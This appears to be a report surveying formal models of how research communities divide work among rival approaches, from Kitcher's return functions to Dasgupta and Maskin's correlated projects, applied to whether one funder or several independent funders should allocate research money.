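# Models of the Division of Cognitive Labor and of Scientific Networks, Applied to Research Funding

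## The question and the terms it needs

The division of cognitive labor is the way a research community spreads its people and money over rival approaches to the same problem. The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave the subject its name, and since about 1990 philosophers and economists have studied it with formal models, in which imaginary researchers choose what to work on and the modeler calculates how well the group does. These models bear on a practical choice in research funding. Suppose a field has five rival approaches to its main problem and wants to find out which one works before it runs out of its ten million dollars. The money can go to one team of experts, which compares all five approaches and decides on all the grants, or to five teams with two million dollars each, which do not consult one another.

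The one team is a single allocator, which is one decision-maker, or several following a shared plan, that chooses all the grants in a field. The five teams are independent allocators, which are funders that each choose grants by their own judgment and without a shared plan. An approach is any line of research that has rivals. Different authors call it a method, a theory, a program or an agenda.

A single allocator can make sure that every approach gets some money and that nobody pays for the same experiment twice, but it may also put all ten million into its favorite approach. Having five allocators keeps the whole field from depending on one team's judgment, although five that have read the same papers may each choose that same favorite independently.

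### Exploration and exploitation

Nobody in the example knows at the start which approach is best, and finding out costs money that could have gone to the approach that already looks good. Exploration means trying options whose value is uncertain, and exploitation means using the option that now looks best. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, counted search, experimentation and play as exploration, and refinement, efficiency and execution as exploitation. An organization needs both, and both draw on the same budget. One that only explores pays for experiments and gets little use out of them, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a mediocre option.

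March also gave a reason to expect a drift toward exploitation. The returns from exploration are less certain, arrive later, and often occur far from the people who made the decision. A grant to a familiar approach may produce papers within a year, while a grant to an untested one may produce nothing for five years and then benefit a different laboratory. Practice makes the imbalance worse, because an organization gets better at whatever it does often, and its growing skill at an inferior activity can keep it from switching to a superior one that it has hardly tried.

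The bandit problem states this trade-off in a form that allows calculation. A gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), each with an unknown payout rate, and can learn about a machine only by playing it. The problem entered statistics in the 1950s, when statisticians were starting to design experiments without fixing the size and composition of the samples beforehand (Robbins 1952, *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*).

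*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives a general version. A chooser has $k$ actions and $n$ rounds. Action $a$ would pay $u_a^i$ in round $i$, but the chooser picks one action $a^i$, receives its payoff and sees no other. Regret is the gap between what the best single action would have earned over all the rounds and what the chooser earned:

$$\text{regret} = \max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_a^i \; - \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_{a^i}^i$$

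A good rule for choosing actions makes the regret per round shrink toward zero over time. Such a rule cannot leave any action untried, because an untried action gives no direct evidence of its quality.

The option that looks best can be the wrong one to fund. For example, a funder might make one grant of a million dollars a year for ten years. Grants to approach A are known to produce a useful result half the time. Approach B is new, and the funder thinks it is equally likely to be good (a useful result 80% of the time) or poor (10%), so the funder expects a grant to B to succeed 45% of the time. A funder who always chooses the option that looks better will fund A every year, expect five useful results in all, and never learn whether B is good.

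Suppose instead that the funder gives the first grant to B. If B succeeds, the chance that it is the good kind rises from one half to eight ninths, its expected success rate rises to about 72%, and the funder stays with it. If B fails, the funder goes back to A. This plan yields 5.85 results on average. By choosing B first, the funder gives up an average of 0.05 results in the first year, but what it learns adds an average of 0.9 results over the next nine years. With only one year left, the funder should pick A, because there would be no later grants in which to use what it learned about B.

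Research is more complicated than a row of slot machines. March noted that new options may appear, and that the odds may change or depend on what other people choose. A grant also changes the approach it funds, because it pays for training and instruments, whereas playing a slot machine doesn't change the machine.

### What a model of a research community is

Some models in this literature are sets of equations that a modeler solves to find the best distribution of researchers. Others are simulations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), the modeler writes a program containing agents, gives each one rules for forming beliefs and choosing projects, and lets them interact step by step. Because chance enters at many points, the modeler runs the program many times (10,000 times per condition in one well-known case),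 then changes one feature of the community and repeats the runs. The modeler might measure success by how often the community agrees on the better of two theories, or by how long it takes to do so.

Many of these simulations build on the bandit problem. Each theory has a fixed probability of success, which the researchers do not know. In every round, researchers test the theory they currently think is better. They then use their own results, and those of any colleagues whose results they can see, to revise that opinion by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence). Modelers call such researchers myopic because they never test a theory just to learn about it. They behave like the funder who pays for A every year.

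Most of the simulations are deliberately simple, which limits their use. A simple model can show that something is possible, for instance that honest and competent researchers could settle on a wrong answer, and this requires correct code but no data. Explaining what happened in an actual field or recommending a policy is harder. Many philosophers hold that a model can do neither without validation, which means checking its assumptions or output against evidence about real science. Modelers have done little of this so far. More often they test robustness by changing the settings, or rebuilding the model on different assumptions, and seeing whether the result holds. Advice about funding is a policy recommendation, so the stricter standard applies to it.

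### Four quantities that arguments about funding run together

People who argue for "more diversity" in research funding may be referring to any of four things: the number of funders, the number of approaches funded, the amount of communication among researchers or among funders, or the degree of shared error. The content of the communication also matters, because experimental results are evidence, while a funder's verdict on a proposal is only an opinion about evidence. A shared error is a mistake that several judges or projects make together because it has a common cause, and the usual measure is correlation. A correlation of zero means that one judge's mistake gives no information about whether another judge is also wrong, and a correlation of one means that they are always wrong together and by matching amounts.

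These quantities can move separately, as some invented fields show.

| The field | Funders | Approaches with money | Communication among funders | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One foundation spreads its grants widely | 1 | 10 | None needed | High: one judgment lies behind every grant |
| Ten foundations each pick the same favorite | 10 | 1 | None | High: all ten relied on one review article |
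| Five foundations meet monthly and go on disagreeing | 5 | 5 | Heavy | Low |
| Five foundations never meet, but hired their staff from one university department | 5 | 5 | None | High |

The field with ten foundations has no variety, though a count of its funders would suggest plenty. The last two fields have the same number of funders and approaches, but a blind spot in that one department's teaching would affect every grant in the last field and perhaps a single grant in the other. Even when funders don't communicate, their mistakes are not independent if they learned the same things from the same people.

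Projects can share sources of error as well as judges. If five approaches all depend on the same data set or untested assumption, and it turns out to be wrong, all five can fail together, no matter how many funders support them.

Choosing five teams with two million dollars each over one team with ten million is certain to change only the number of funders. Whether the other three also change depends on who the five teams are and how they decide.

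### Which quantity each family of models varies

In *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg (2010) compared three families of models that philosophers had built. In the models of Kitcher and Michael Strevens, the number of researchers on each approach varies. Each approach has a success function, which gives its chance of success for any number of people working on it. A researcher entering the field sees how many people each approach already has, calculates how much one more would add to its chance of success, and considers the likely reward. That reward often follows the priority rule, the custom of giving credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Everyone knows what everyone else is doing, so communication is always at its maximum.

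Network models, which the philosophers Kevin Zollman and Patrick Grim introduced, vary who communicates with whom. Points represent researchers, and lines represent the channels between them. In a cycle, each researcher hears from two neighbors, and in a complete network, each hears from everyone. The list of hypotheses stays fixed, the network doesn't change during a run, and all the researchers reason in the same way.

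Weisberg and the philosopher Ryan Muldoon vary how researchers search. Their models use an epistemic landscape, a map on which each point is a possible project, nearby points are similar projects, and height is the value of the result. Researchers move over the map seeing only what lies close to them. Some ignore their colleagues, some move toward the best spot a colleague has already explored, and some, the "mavericks", prefer ground that nobody has visited. The number of approaches the community tries is an output of the simulation rather than a value the modeler sets.

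None of the three families varies the number of funders, because none contains a funder. All of them start with individual scientists, who respond to grants and prizes as part of their environment. Weisberg is interested in unplanned coordination, an idea the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi championed earlier. The nearest thing to a budget in Weisberg's chapter is a common pool of resource units, from which a maverick uses ten per round and a follower one. No agent decides who gets them. Simulations that contain a funder are rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists grant allocation among its "additional themes" and cites three papers on it, by two authors. Shared error is the main variable in other models, largely from economics and the theory of group judgment.

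Applying a network model to funding therefore means treating each simulated researcher as a funder and each line between two researchers as an exchange of results between funders. This analogy is weak in one respect, because a researcher in a bandit simulation works on one approach at a time, whereas a funder can pay for several in the same year. A single allocator therefore differs from a complete network. Researchers in a complete network see the same results but choose separately, and once they hold the same opinion they all choose the same approach, whereas a single allocator with that opinion can still split the money between approaches.

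### Fields before a first paradigm

All these models assume that researchers can recognize a success when they get one, but in some fields researchers disagree about what counts as a success. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn described such fields in *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his 1962 book on scientific revolutions. He used "paradigm" to mean an achievement impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival schools and open-ended enough to leave them problems to work on. Newton's *Opticks* was a paradigm for the study of light. Before Newton, several schools competed, each with its own theory and favorite observations. Because they had no shared body of belief, every writer on optics had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and was fairly free to choose which experiments counted.

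Kuhn's fuller example is electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of its nature as there were important experimenters. One group took attraction and the generation of charge by friction as fundamental and treated repulsion as a side effect. Another gave attraction and repulsion equal standing. A third thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors. Most of the experimenters read one another's work, yet their theories had little more than a family resemblance. They also could not easily tell which facts mattered. Almost none of the early accounts mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the effect looked mechanical rather than electrical.

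Researchers came to agree on a theory of electricity through the school that thought of it as a fluid. The school's theory could not easily explain many known cases of attraction and repulsion, but the idea of a fluid led several members to try to bottle it. Their attempts produced the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge, which at least two people invented independently in the early 1740s. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did the most to persuade the field to accept his theory. A funder in 1740 who ranked the schools by how many known effects they could explain would have had little reason to favor this one. This is a limited argument for continuing to support approaches that look weak, because Kuhn was describing a school that succeeded, and the same funder would also have met schools that led nowhere.

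In his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn withdrew part of this account. He now thought that the early schools each have a paradigm too, and that a maturing field acquires a different kind, one that picks out puzzles, gives clues to their solution and assures a clever researcher of success. The word "preparadigmatic" is still used for a field without agreed problems, methods or standards of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that even progress within one school is slow in such a field, because so much effort goes into arguing with the other schools over fundamentals. Funding the field is also harder because expert reviewers come from the schools, and each is likely to judge a proposal by his or her own school's standards.

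The last case is AI safety research, which tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The report includes it because the field is small and has no agreed methods. One grantmaker also gives far more money to it than any other, so the choice between a single allocator and several independent ones has practical consequences for the field.

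## Dividing researchers among rival approaches

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how many researchers should work on an approach that looks worse than its rival. He began with phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials released. In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe accepted the theory, but by 1804 it had been abandoned. Suppose that one day in 1787 an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier lowered the support for phlogiston from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist always worked on the better-supported theory, they would all have switched theories as soon as the news arrived. Kitcher called such a community badly run, because with the evidence so evenly balanced, some chemists should have been working on each theory.

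A field can benefit when a few researchers keep working on a theory despite strong evidence against it. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent, yet Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists went on developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Kitcher thought geology was better off for it, even if du Toit was being unreasonable. He also thought chemistry was better off for Joseph Priestley's defense of phlogiston, although the theory was wrong and nearly everyone else had given it up.

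Kitcher argued that the conflict remains even though a scientist can believe one theory and work on another. Someone who only wants true beliefs for herself has no reason to spend years on a theory that is probably false. She has a reason only once she considers what her colleagues are doing.

### The best split

For the calculation Kitcher used a choice between methods. Chemists want to find the structure of a molecule, either from X-ray photographs or by guessing and building physical models, and everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance. Kitcher gave each method's success function, which he called a return function, this form for $n$ people:

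$$p_i(n) = p_i\,(1 - e^{-kn})$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance of success with unlimited staff, and $k$ measures how quickly extra people bring the chance up to that ceiling. Each additional person adds less than the one before. Kitcher also assumed that at most one of the two methods can succeed, so a community of $N$ researchers with $n$ on the better method has a total chance of

$$p_1(1 - e^{-kn}) + p_2(1 - e^{-k(N-n)})$$

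This total is highest when the last person on each method adds the same amount, because otherwise it would help to move someone. Setting the two marginal returns equal gives

$$k p_1 e^{-kn} = k p_2 e^{-k(N-n)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{N}{2} + \frac{\ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

The better method should get half the community plus a number of researchers that doesn't depend on the community's size. Everyone should work on it only if $kN$ is no greater than $\ln p_1 - \ln p_2$. That happens when the community is small, when adding researchers raises a method's chance of success slowly, or when the better method is far more promising than the other.

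Suppose, using invented numbers, that approach A is right with probability 0.7 and approach B with probability 0.3. Each researcher on the right approach has a 0.2 chance of finding the answer, independently of the others, so $n$ researchers all miss it with probability $0.8^n$. The first researcher on A raises the field's chance of success by 0.14, and the first on B raises it by 0.06. A fifth researcher on A would add only 0.057, so a field of five does best with four on A and one on B. For ten researchers, the formula gives 6.9 on A, and the best whole-number split is 7 to 3. The field then succeeds with probability 0.70, compared with 0.62 if everyone works on A.

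In a field of 100 researchers, the best split would be 52 on approach A and 48 on its rival, even though A is more than twice as likely to be right. Fifty researchers are enough to find nearly everything either approach can deliver, so a 53rd researcher on A would add almost nothing.

Kitcher also worked out a version for theories, in which urgency matters. If everyone works on one theory, the community gains $u_1$ when that theory is true and loses $u_1$ when it is false. If the community divides, it may settle the dispute later, which is worth a smaller amount $u_2$. With support of $q_1$ and $q_2$ for the two theories, and a chance $p$ that a fully staffed true theory overcomes its problems, dividing is better when

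$$p\,u_2 > (q_1 - q_2)\,u_1$$

If support is 0.55 and 0.45 and $p$ is 0.8, the later settlement needs to be worth only an eighth of $u_1$. A community that has to act on its theory soon values a late answer very little, so it has more reason to concentrate its researchers.

### Why researchers miss the best split, and how credit can help

If every researcher chooses the approach more likely to succeed, they will all choose A. Knowing where the others are working doesn't change this if each researcher wants to belong to the group that finds the answer. If nine colleagues are already on A, joining them puts her in a group with a 0.62 chance of success, while starting on B gives her a 0.06 chance. She would choose B only if she cared about the whole field's chance of success, an aim Kitcher called altruistic.

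Kitcher then imagined a community of "ruthless egoists", who want only the prize for solving the problem. Everyone on the successful approach has an equal chance at the prize, so a researcher's expected share is the chance that her approach succeeds divided by the number of people on it. Someone on A will move to B when

$$\frac{p_2(N-n+1)}{N-n+1} > \frac{p_1(n)}{n}$$

Crowding now lowers each researcher's own expected reward. If all twenty members of a larger field worked on A, each could expect about 0.035 of a prize, while the first to leave for B could expect 0.06. People would keep leaving until 16 worked on A and 4 on B. In the ten-person field, however, each researcher on A expects 0.0625 of a prize, so nobody gains by leaving.

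| How researchers choose | Ten researchers (A–B) | Chance of success | Twenty researchers (A–B) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To give the field its best chance | 7–3 | 0.70 | 12–8 | 0.90 |
| The likelier approach | 10–0 | 0.62 | 20–0 | 0.69 |
| The larger expected share of credit | 10–0 | 0.62 | 16–4 | 0.86 |

In this example, it is worth having someone work on approach B once the field has five researchers, but researchers seeking credit won't choose B until the field has eleven. A small field can't rely on the pursuit of credit to divide its researchers between approaches, because its favored approach isn't crowded enough for anyone to gain by switching.

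Not every small field should diversify. If the problem were harder, so that each researcher on the right approach had only a 0.05 chance of solving it, all ten should work on A, and B should get its first researcher only when the field reached eighteen. Ten people would leave so much of A unexplored that an eleventh would still be more useful there than on B.

Large communities can also get stuck on one approach when a rival achieves little until enough people work on it. Kitcher modeled this with an S-shaped return function. Suppose that thirty researchers are all on A and that either approach needs ten people to reach its maximum chance of success. Each researcher on A expects about 0.023 of a prize. One who left for B would expect 0.008, and three who left together would still lose slightly. If four left together, each would expect 0.026, and others would then follow until there were 21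 on A and 9 on B. The field's chance of success would rise from 0.70 to 0.99. Kitcher's remedy was the laboratory director, who can switch approaches and take a group of students along. A funder can also move a group by paying for a whole team at once, an advantage that many small grants to separate individuals would lack.

### The case for the priority rule

Kitcher assumed a prize and asked how researchers would divide themselves among approaches to pursue it. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, asked why science should reward researchers by the priority rule, which gives nothing to someone who was a week from the same discovery and ignores effort and talent. He defended the rule as a way to distribute researchers among research programs so that society benefits most.

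He compared it with other ways of paying for the same work. One was a scheme he called Marge, which *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) describes as paying scientists according to how much they raise their own program's chance of success. In the ten-person example, Marge would produce the best split, because each researcher would join the program where she added the most. This assumes that A and B can't both be right.

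Strevens studied cases where two programs can both succeed and the second success is worth little. If their chances are $s_1$ and $s_2$ and they succeed independently, society's chance of the discovery is $s_1 + s_2 - s_1 s_2$. Work on the weaker program then matters only if the stronger one fails. Marge doesn't account for this, so too many people join the weaker program. Under the priority rule, a program that comes second earns nothing, so its members expect a smaller reward when the rival is likely to succeed first. More researchers therefore choose the stronger program, which brings the split closer to the best one.

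How much this matters depends on the numbers. If A and B in the twenty-person field can both succeed, independently, with ceilings of 0.7 and 0.3 on their chances, Marge again produces a 12 to 8 split. The best split is now 14 to 6, but it would raise the chance of success only from 0.739 to 0.742.

If a more generous scheme gave full credit to every researcher who found the answer, each person on A in the original example would expect 0.14 of a prize and each on B 0.06, however many people worked on A, so nobody would choose B. Credit spreads researchers out only to the extent that those who find the answer after someone else receive less of it.

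The defense also assumes that a second success adds little, which is true only if the first result was correct. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argued that Kitcher and Strevens assumed findings would replicate, and that the priority rule discourages researchers from checking them. Zollman's talk *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science* (2016) used an economic model to test whether credit increases effort and allocates it well, and reached mixed conclusions.

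### What researchers know about one another's work

Muldoon and Weisberg doubted that real scientists know the return functions or how many people are already working on each approach, so they built simulations to see what happens without this knowledge. They used the Marge reward scheme and had 500 simulated researchers choose between an easier and a harder project. Both projects had the same maximum return, but the harder one needed more people to reach it. When the researchers all had full knowledge, they divided themselves well, with most on the harder project.

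Muldoon and Weisberg then placed the researchers at random on a surface of 35 by 35 units, where distance represented how far apart they were in communication. Each researcher could see only the colleagues within a set range. At a range of 24 units, everyone saw everyone. At 12 units or less, most researchers chose the easier project, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one. A researcher who sees only a few colleagues thinks the easier project is less crowded than it is, and so overestimates what one more person would add to it.

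In another set of runs, all the researchers could see one another but disagreed about how easy the projects were. Their opinions were correct on average. The true values for ease were 0.02 and 0.03, and when opinions varied around them with a standard deviation of 0.005, about 1% of the researchers ended up on the wrong project. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the share was 7%, and close to 12% when one project was made much easier than the other. These errors are small compared with those caused by limited sight. When Muldoon and Weisberg combined limited sight with disagreement, the two kinds of error partly cancelled if researchers could see only a short distance, which Muldoon and Weisberg regarded as an accident.

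Scientists could perhaps do better by treating the colleagues they know as a sample of the field. Muldoon and Weisberg replied that people mostly know others who work on similar things, and that few know how large their field is. They conceded that in some very small subfields everyone may know what everyone else is doing. Disagreement about the return functions is therefore the more serious problem for a small field. In a run with 50 researchers, even the smallest amount of disagreement put about 17% of them on the wrong project, and this time too many chose the harder one. An outsider who assumed that researchers always crowd into the easy project would have tried to move even more of them to the harder one.

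These results weaken the claim that competition for credit explains how science divides its labor. Muldoon and Weisberg expected the priority rule to make the crowding worse. They proposed models in which researchers learn as they go, an idea they developed in their landscape model. The simulations suggest a cheap measure for funders, publishing a list of who is working on what.

### Fields with more than one standard of success

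A prize can attract researchers only if they agree on what would win it. In *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, De Langhe and Greiff (2010) argued that Kitcher's model covers only the special case of a field with one standard, a shared view of which problems matter and what counts as solving them. In a field with several standards, researchers who share a standard still compete with one another for the prize, but they also want more people to adopt that standard, because the recognition, funding and jobs that come with a solution depend on how many people care about the problem. A large group therefore attracts newcomers instead of deterring them.

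In one simulation, 1,000 researchers chose each period among five clusters of work, each with its own standard. A researcher's score for a cluster was a personal preference between 0 and 1, plus a number $c$ times the cluster's share of the field's output. With $c$ at zero, the clusters stayed about equal in size. In a run with $c$ at 0.75, one cluster grew to more than 40% of the field, then declined as its members retired and others replaced them. When $c$ was 1 or more, a single cluster eventually made up the whole field permanently, because a cluster with all the output gets a bonus that no difference in preferences can outweigh. Letting researchers grow attached to the clusters they had worked in delayed this outcome from about 66 periods to several hundred, but did not prevent it.

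De Langhe and Greiff's model shows that an early lead can decide which standard a field settles on. It can't show that the field will settle on a bad one, because it doesn't rank the clusters by quality. The value of $c$ in any real field is also unknown. Still, De Langhe and Greiff had preparadigmatic fields in mind, and in those fields Kitcher's optimism about credit has little support. Someone who solves a problem by the standards of a small school may get no credit from the larger ones. A funder could partly offset this by paying for work in small schools, but would have to judge that work by standards that most of the field rejects.

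### Who gets the credit in practice

Strevens described the scientific community as awarding prestige. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, pointed out that individuals award it, one at a time, as they hear about a discovery and attach a name to it. For example, in 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics, but few people noticed. John Bell found the flaw again in 1964, when physicists were ready to take an interest, and received the credit.

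Rubin and Schneider simulated this process in a network of 100 scientists, in which newcomers preferred to connect with people who already had many connections. Two scientists made the same discovery at the same time, and each of the others credited whichever one they heard about first. Well-connected scientists won credit more often, although their work was no better. In another simulation, the scientists also chose between two research programs. The field started at the best split, 70 to 30, but newcomers considered how often people from their own social group had recently won credit in each program. The field quickly drifted away from the best split because researchers went where they expected recognition, which is a poor guide to where an extra person would help the most.

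Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much credit goes to the team that comes second. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where structural biologists deposit the molecular structures they have worked out. Deposits stay hidden until about the time of publication, so Hill and Stein could identify cases where two teams had finished the same structure without knowing about each other. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. The scooped team's project was only 2.6% less likely to be published, but its paper was nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. It also received 21% fewer citations, which left it with 44% of the pair's total.

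A 44% share is far more than the zero that a strict priority rule would give the losing team. The more credit a second team gets, the less a researcher loses by joining a crowded approach, so actual rewards should spread people out less than Strevens's argument requires. But researchers act on the rewards they expect. The 822 structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein predicted that being scooped would cut a paper's citations by 59%, which would leave the loser only about 29% of the total. They also put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, while the recorded rate was 3%. Exaggerated fear of losing may therefore cause some of the spreading out that the models attribute to the reward itself. If so, better information about races could make crowded topics more attractive.

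The same data support Rubin and Schneider on reputation. When a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one, it received 65% of the two papers' combined citations. An obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. These figures come from a single field where questions have one right answer, and the races are between teams doing the same project. Nobody has comparable figures for teams that reach one goal by rival approaches.

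### What a funder would have to know

Kitcher illustrated the best division of researchers among rival approaches by imagining a "philosopher-monarch" who judges the merits of theories unerringly and has complete control over the scientific workforce. A single funder has neither that judgment nor that control. To calculate the best division, it would need to know the chance that each approach is right, how much additional researchers would help, and how many people already work on each approach with funding from other sources.

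A funder can find out how many people are working on each approach, but each approach's chance of success is much harder to determine. Muldoon and Weisberg argued that an approach either rests on correct assumptions or doesn't, so its real chance of success, given enough work, is one or zero. Phlogiston chemists, for example, were never going to find the principles of chemical reactions. On this view, a figure such as 0.7 expresses how someone would bet, and two well-informed funders can bet differently.

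The funder's estimate doesn't have to be exact. In the ten-person example, a funder who believed that A had a 0.8 chance of being right would split the researchers 8 to 2, and the field's true chance of success would be 0.69 instead of the best possible 0.70. A funder with no idea which approach was better could split them evenly and get 0.67. But a funder who put A's chance at 0.9 would place all ten on A and get 0.62, so overconfidence does more harm here than complete ignorance. Underestimating how much each researcher can achieve leads to the same allocation, because A then never looks crowded enough to justify a second approach.

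Suppose that five independent funders each support two of the ten researchers. If each funder backs the likelier approach, all ten researchers still work on A. But if each wants the field as a whole to succeed, and they decide in turn, knowing what earlier grants went to, they reach a split of 6 to 4 and a 0.69 chance of success, almost as good as the best plan. Nobody has to be in charge. Deciding in turn matters because five funders who noticed at the same time that A was crowded might all move to B.

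The calculation also treats the chances of A and B as fixed in relation to each other, whereas the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin studied what happens when that relation varies. It also assumes that researchers can switch approaches freely. A funder can redirect money, but a crystallographer may need years to become good at anything else. Viola's *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* points out this difficulty and concludes that institutions should plan training and recruitment well. A funder who follows that advice has to decide which approaches to support when students enter the field, before much of the evidence is available.

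Kitcher and Strevens took the list of approaches as given, but De Langhe (2014) noted in *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* that new theories come from the same labor that develops the old ones. In his simulation, a theory becomes more attractive as more people adopt it and less attractive as work on it accumulates, and researchers can start a new theory once the existing ones have lost enough appeal. The field goes through cycles in which one theory dominates, then declines and is replaced by others. If a funder divided all researchers among existing approaches, even optimally, nobody would be free to invent a new one.

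## Projects and judgements that fail together

A second approach helps a field only when it succeeds where the first one fails. How often that happens depends on what the two have in common. Kitcher assumed that at most one of his methods could work, and Strevens assumed that two programs succeed or fail independently. Real projects often fail together more than either assumption implies. Two laboratories that rely on the same faulty antibody will probably both get wrong results, so funding the second one helps the field very little.

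### When only the best result counts

Suppose an investor backs two ventures, each with an even chance of paying $10 million and otherwise paying nothing. The expected total is $10 million whether or not the ventures tend to succeed together, because each adds $5 million to it. Choosing unrelated ventures makes the total less variable but doesn't raise its average.

Now suppose the ventures are two attempts to develop the same vaccine, which is worth $10 million to society, and that a second vaccine would add nothing. Variety then raises the expected value itself. If the attempts always succeed or fail together, the expected value is $5 million. It rises to $7.5 million if they are independent, and to the full $10 million if exactly one of them is certain to work.

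A wide range of possible outcomes also becomes an advantage when only the best result counts, because a terrible result is no worse than a mediocre one if nobody uses either. *The optimal management of research portfolios* agrees that the problem differs from the financial one, but points out that risky projects are harder to monitor. A manager who ignores this will choose too many of them.

### Two teams and one prize

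Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, asked whether competing teams would choose projects that differ enough from each other. They imagined two equally able teams, each choosing a project from a line that runs from 0 to 1. The closer two projects are on the line, the more strongly their results are correlated. The most conventional project is at the midpoint, and costs rise toward either end because unusual research needs unusual materials. If the results are worth $x_1$ and $x_2$, society receives

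$$\max\{x_1, x_2\} - \text{the cost of both projects}$$

The team with the better result wins a prize equal to that result's full value, and the other team gets nothing. Each team wants to win, though it makes no difference to society which one does.

In an invented example, two teams compete for a $10 million prize. Each has a 0.3 chance of success, and if both succeed, each is equally likely to be first. If both use the usual approach, they always succeed or fail together, so each team expects $1.5 million and society expects $3 million. If one team moves to an unrelated approach with the same chance of success, each team expects $2.55 million and society expects $5.1 million. The move is worth $2.1 million to society, but half of that goes to the rival, which can now win when the team that moved fails. If the new approach costs an extra $1.5 million, the team will therefore keep the usual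 one, even though moving would leave society $0.6 million better off.

Dasgupta and Maskin proved that this happens generally in their model. Competing teams choose projects that are too highly correlated (Proposition 2). The same is true when projects either succeed or fail (Proposition 3). In that version all projects cost the same, but unconventional ones are less likely to work, and the prize no longer has to equal the full social value. Dasgupta and Maskin concluded that academics work on projects that are "far too similar".

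The result depends on it being costly for the teams to choose different projects. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986) studied a similar race in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* and found that neither society nor the firms have any preference for correlation in itself. Dasgupta and Maskin's model is consistent with this in one respect, since both teams would go to opposite ends of the line without encouragement if moving apart were free. In the example, moving raises a team's own expected prize by $1.05 million, so the team stays put only if moving costs more than that. Such costs are common in research, where an unusual approach may have no trained staff or ready-made instruments.

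Competition for the prize can also lead teams to take too much risk. Dasgupta and Maskin considered a team whose rival's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. The team can choose a project with the same range or one that ranges from 3 to 6. With the riskier project, the team's expected prize rises by 0.28 and the rival's falls by 0.06, so society gains 0.22. If the riskier project costs an extra 0.25, the team will still choose it, and society will lose 0.03. A funder therefore can't get more variety just by rewarding boldness, because competing teams may already take too many risks while working on similar projects.

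The model has only two teams, and both know how likely each possible result is and what the other's projects cost. Proposition 2 also assumes that very good and very bad results mirror each other, which poorly describes a field with many failures and a few enormous successes. Multiple discoveries, in which several people independently find the same thing, show that projects are correlated, but not how common the problem is, because some duplication is worth its cost. Dasgupta and Maskin concluded only tentatively that there is too much duplication.

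*The road not taken* (Letina 2016) models many firms and many possible approaches, exactly one of which will work. All are equally likely to be the right one, and they differ only in cost. Cheap approaches attract many firms and expensive ones few or none. In a large class of these models, the firms together try too few approaches. A merger reduces duplication, but it also reduces variety unless it makes the firms more efficient. The US Department of Justice had this concern in 1998, when it blocked a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The Department of Defense provided most of the research money and would have remained the main funder, but officials worried that fewer companies would be thinking of approaches.

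### From competing teams to funders

A single allocator that pays both teams in the example bears both costs and cares only about the better of their two results, so it would count the whole $2.1 million gain and pay for the unusual approach. Five funders who each want to have backed the winner are in the same position as the competing teams, and will give too many grants to the usual approach. If the funders only want the problem solved, the conflict disappears, because none of them minds when another funder's grantee wins. Dasgupta and Maskin's argument is therefore a reason to worry about competition for credit among independent allocators, and favors a single allocator that can tell which projects are alike.

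Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002), in *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, asked why one organization couldn't do everything a group of firms can do and also coordinate. It can in a simple case, where projects either succeed or fail. A monopolist with a fixed research budget then divides it among projects exactly as society would want, because both want the highest chance of at least one success. Farrell and colleagues also discussed an earlier result by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, that an industry runs the same number of projects however many firms it has if those firms compete hard on price. Under such competition, a second success adds nothing to any firm's profits, although customers pay less when it comes from a second firm. The result doesn't hold under milder competition. In one example that Farrell and colleagues calculated, the number of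 projects was highest with four firms and fell when there were more.

Dasgupta and Maskin's conclusion is compatible with Strevens's defense of the same winner-takes-all reward in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, because the priority rule can be better than its alternatives and still leave projects too similar. Strevens compared the rule with other ways of rewarding scientists, and asked which comes closest to the best split between two given programs. Dasgupta and Maskin compared the rule's effect with the best possible outcome, and let the teams choose how similar their projects would be.

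In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens himself looked at how the rule can fail. Herding means that one program has many more researchers than it should. He argued that if scientists are biased toward a program, other forces may slow the crowding but won't fully undo it. He compared the outcome with the choices of an imaginary Superintendent, and thought that even the National Science Foundation, a large US government funder, had minuscule power over the division of labor by comparison. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) adds that a race for one famous problem can draw too much effort away from other work, and that there is no general reason to expect scientists' individual strategies to be best for society.

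### The best of several correlated projects

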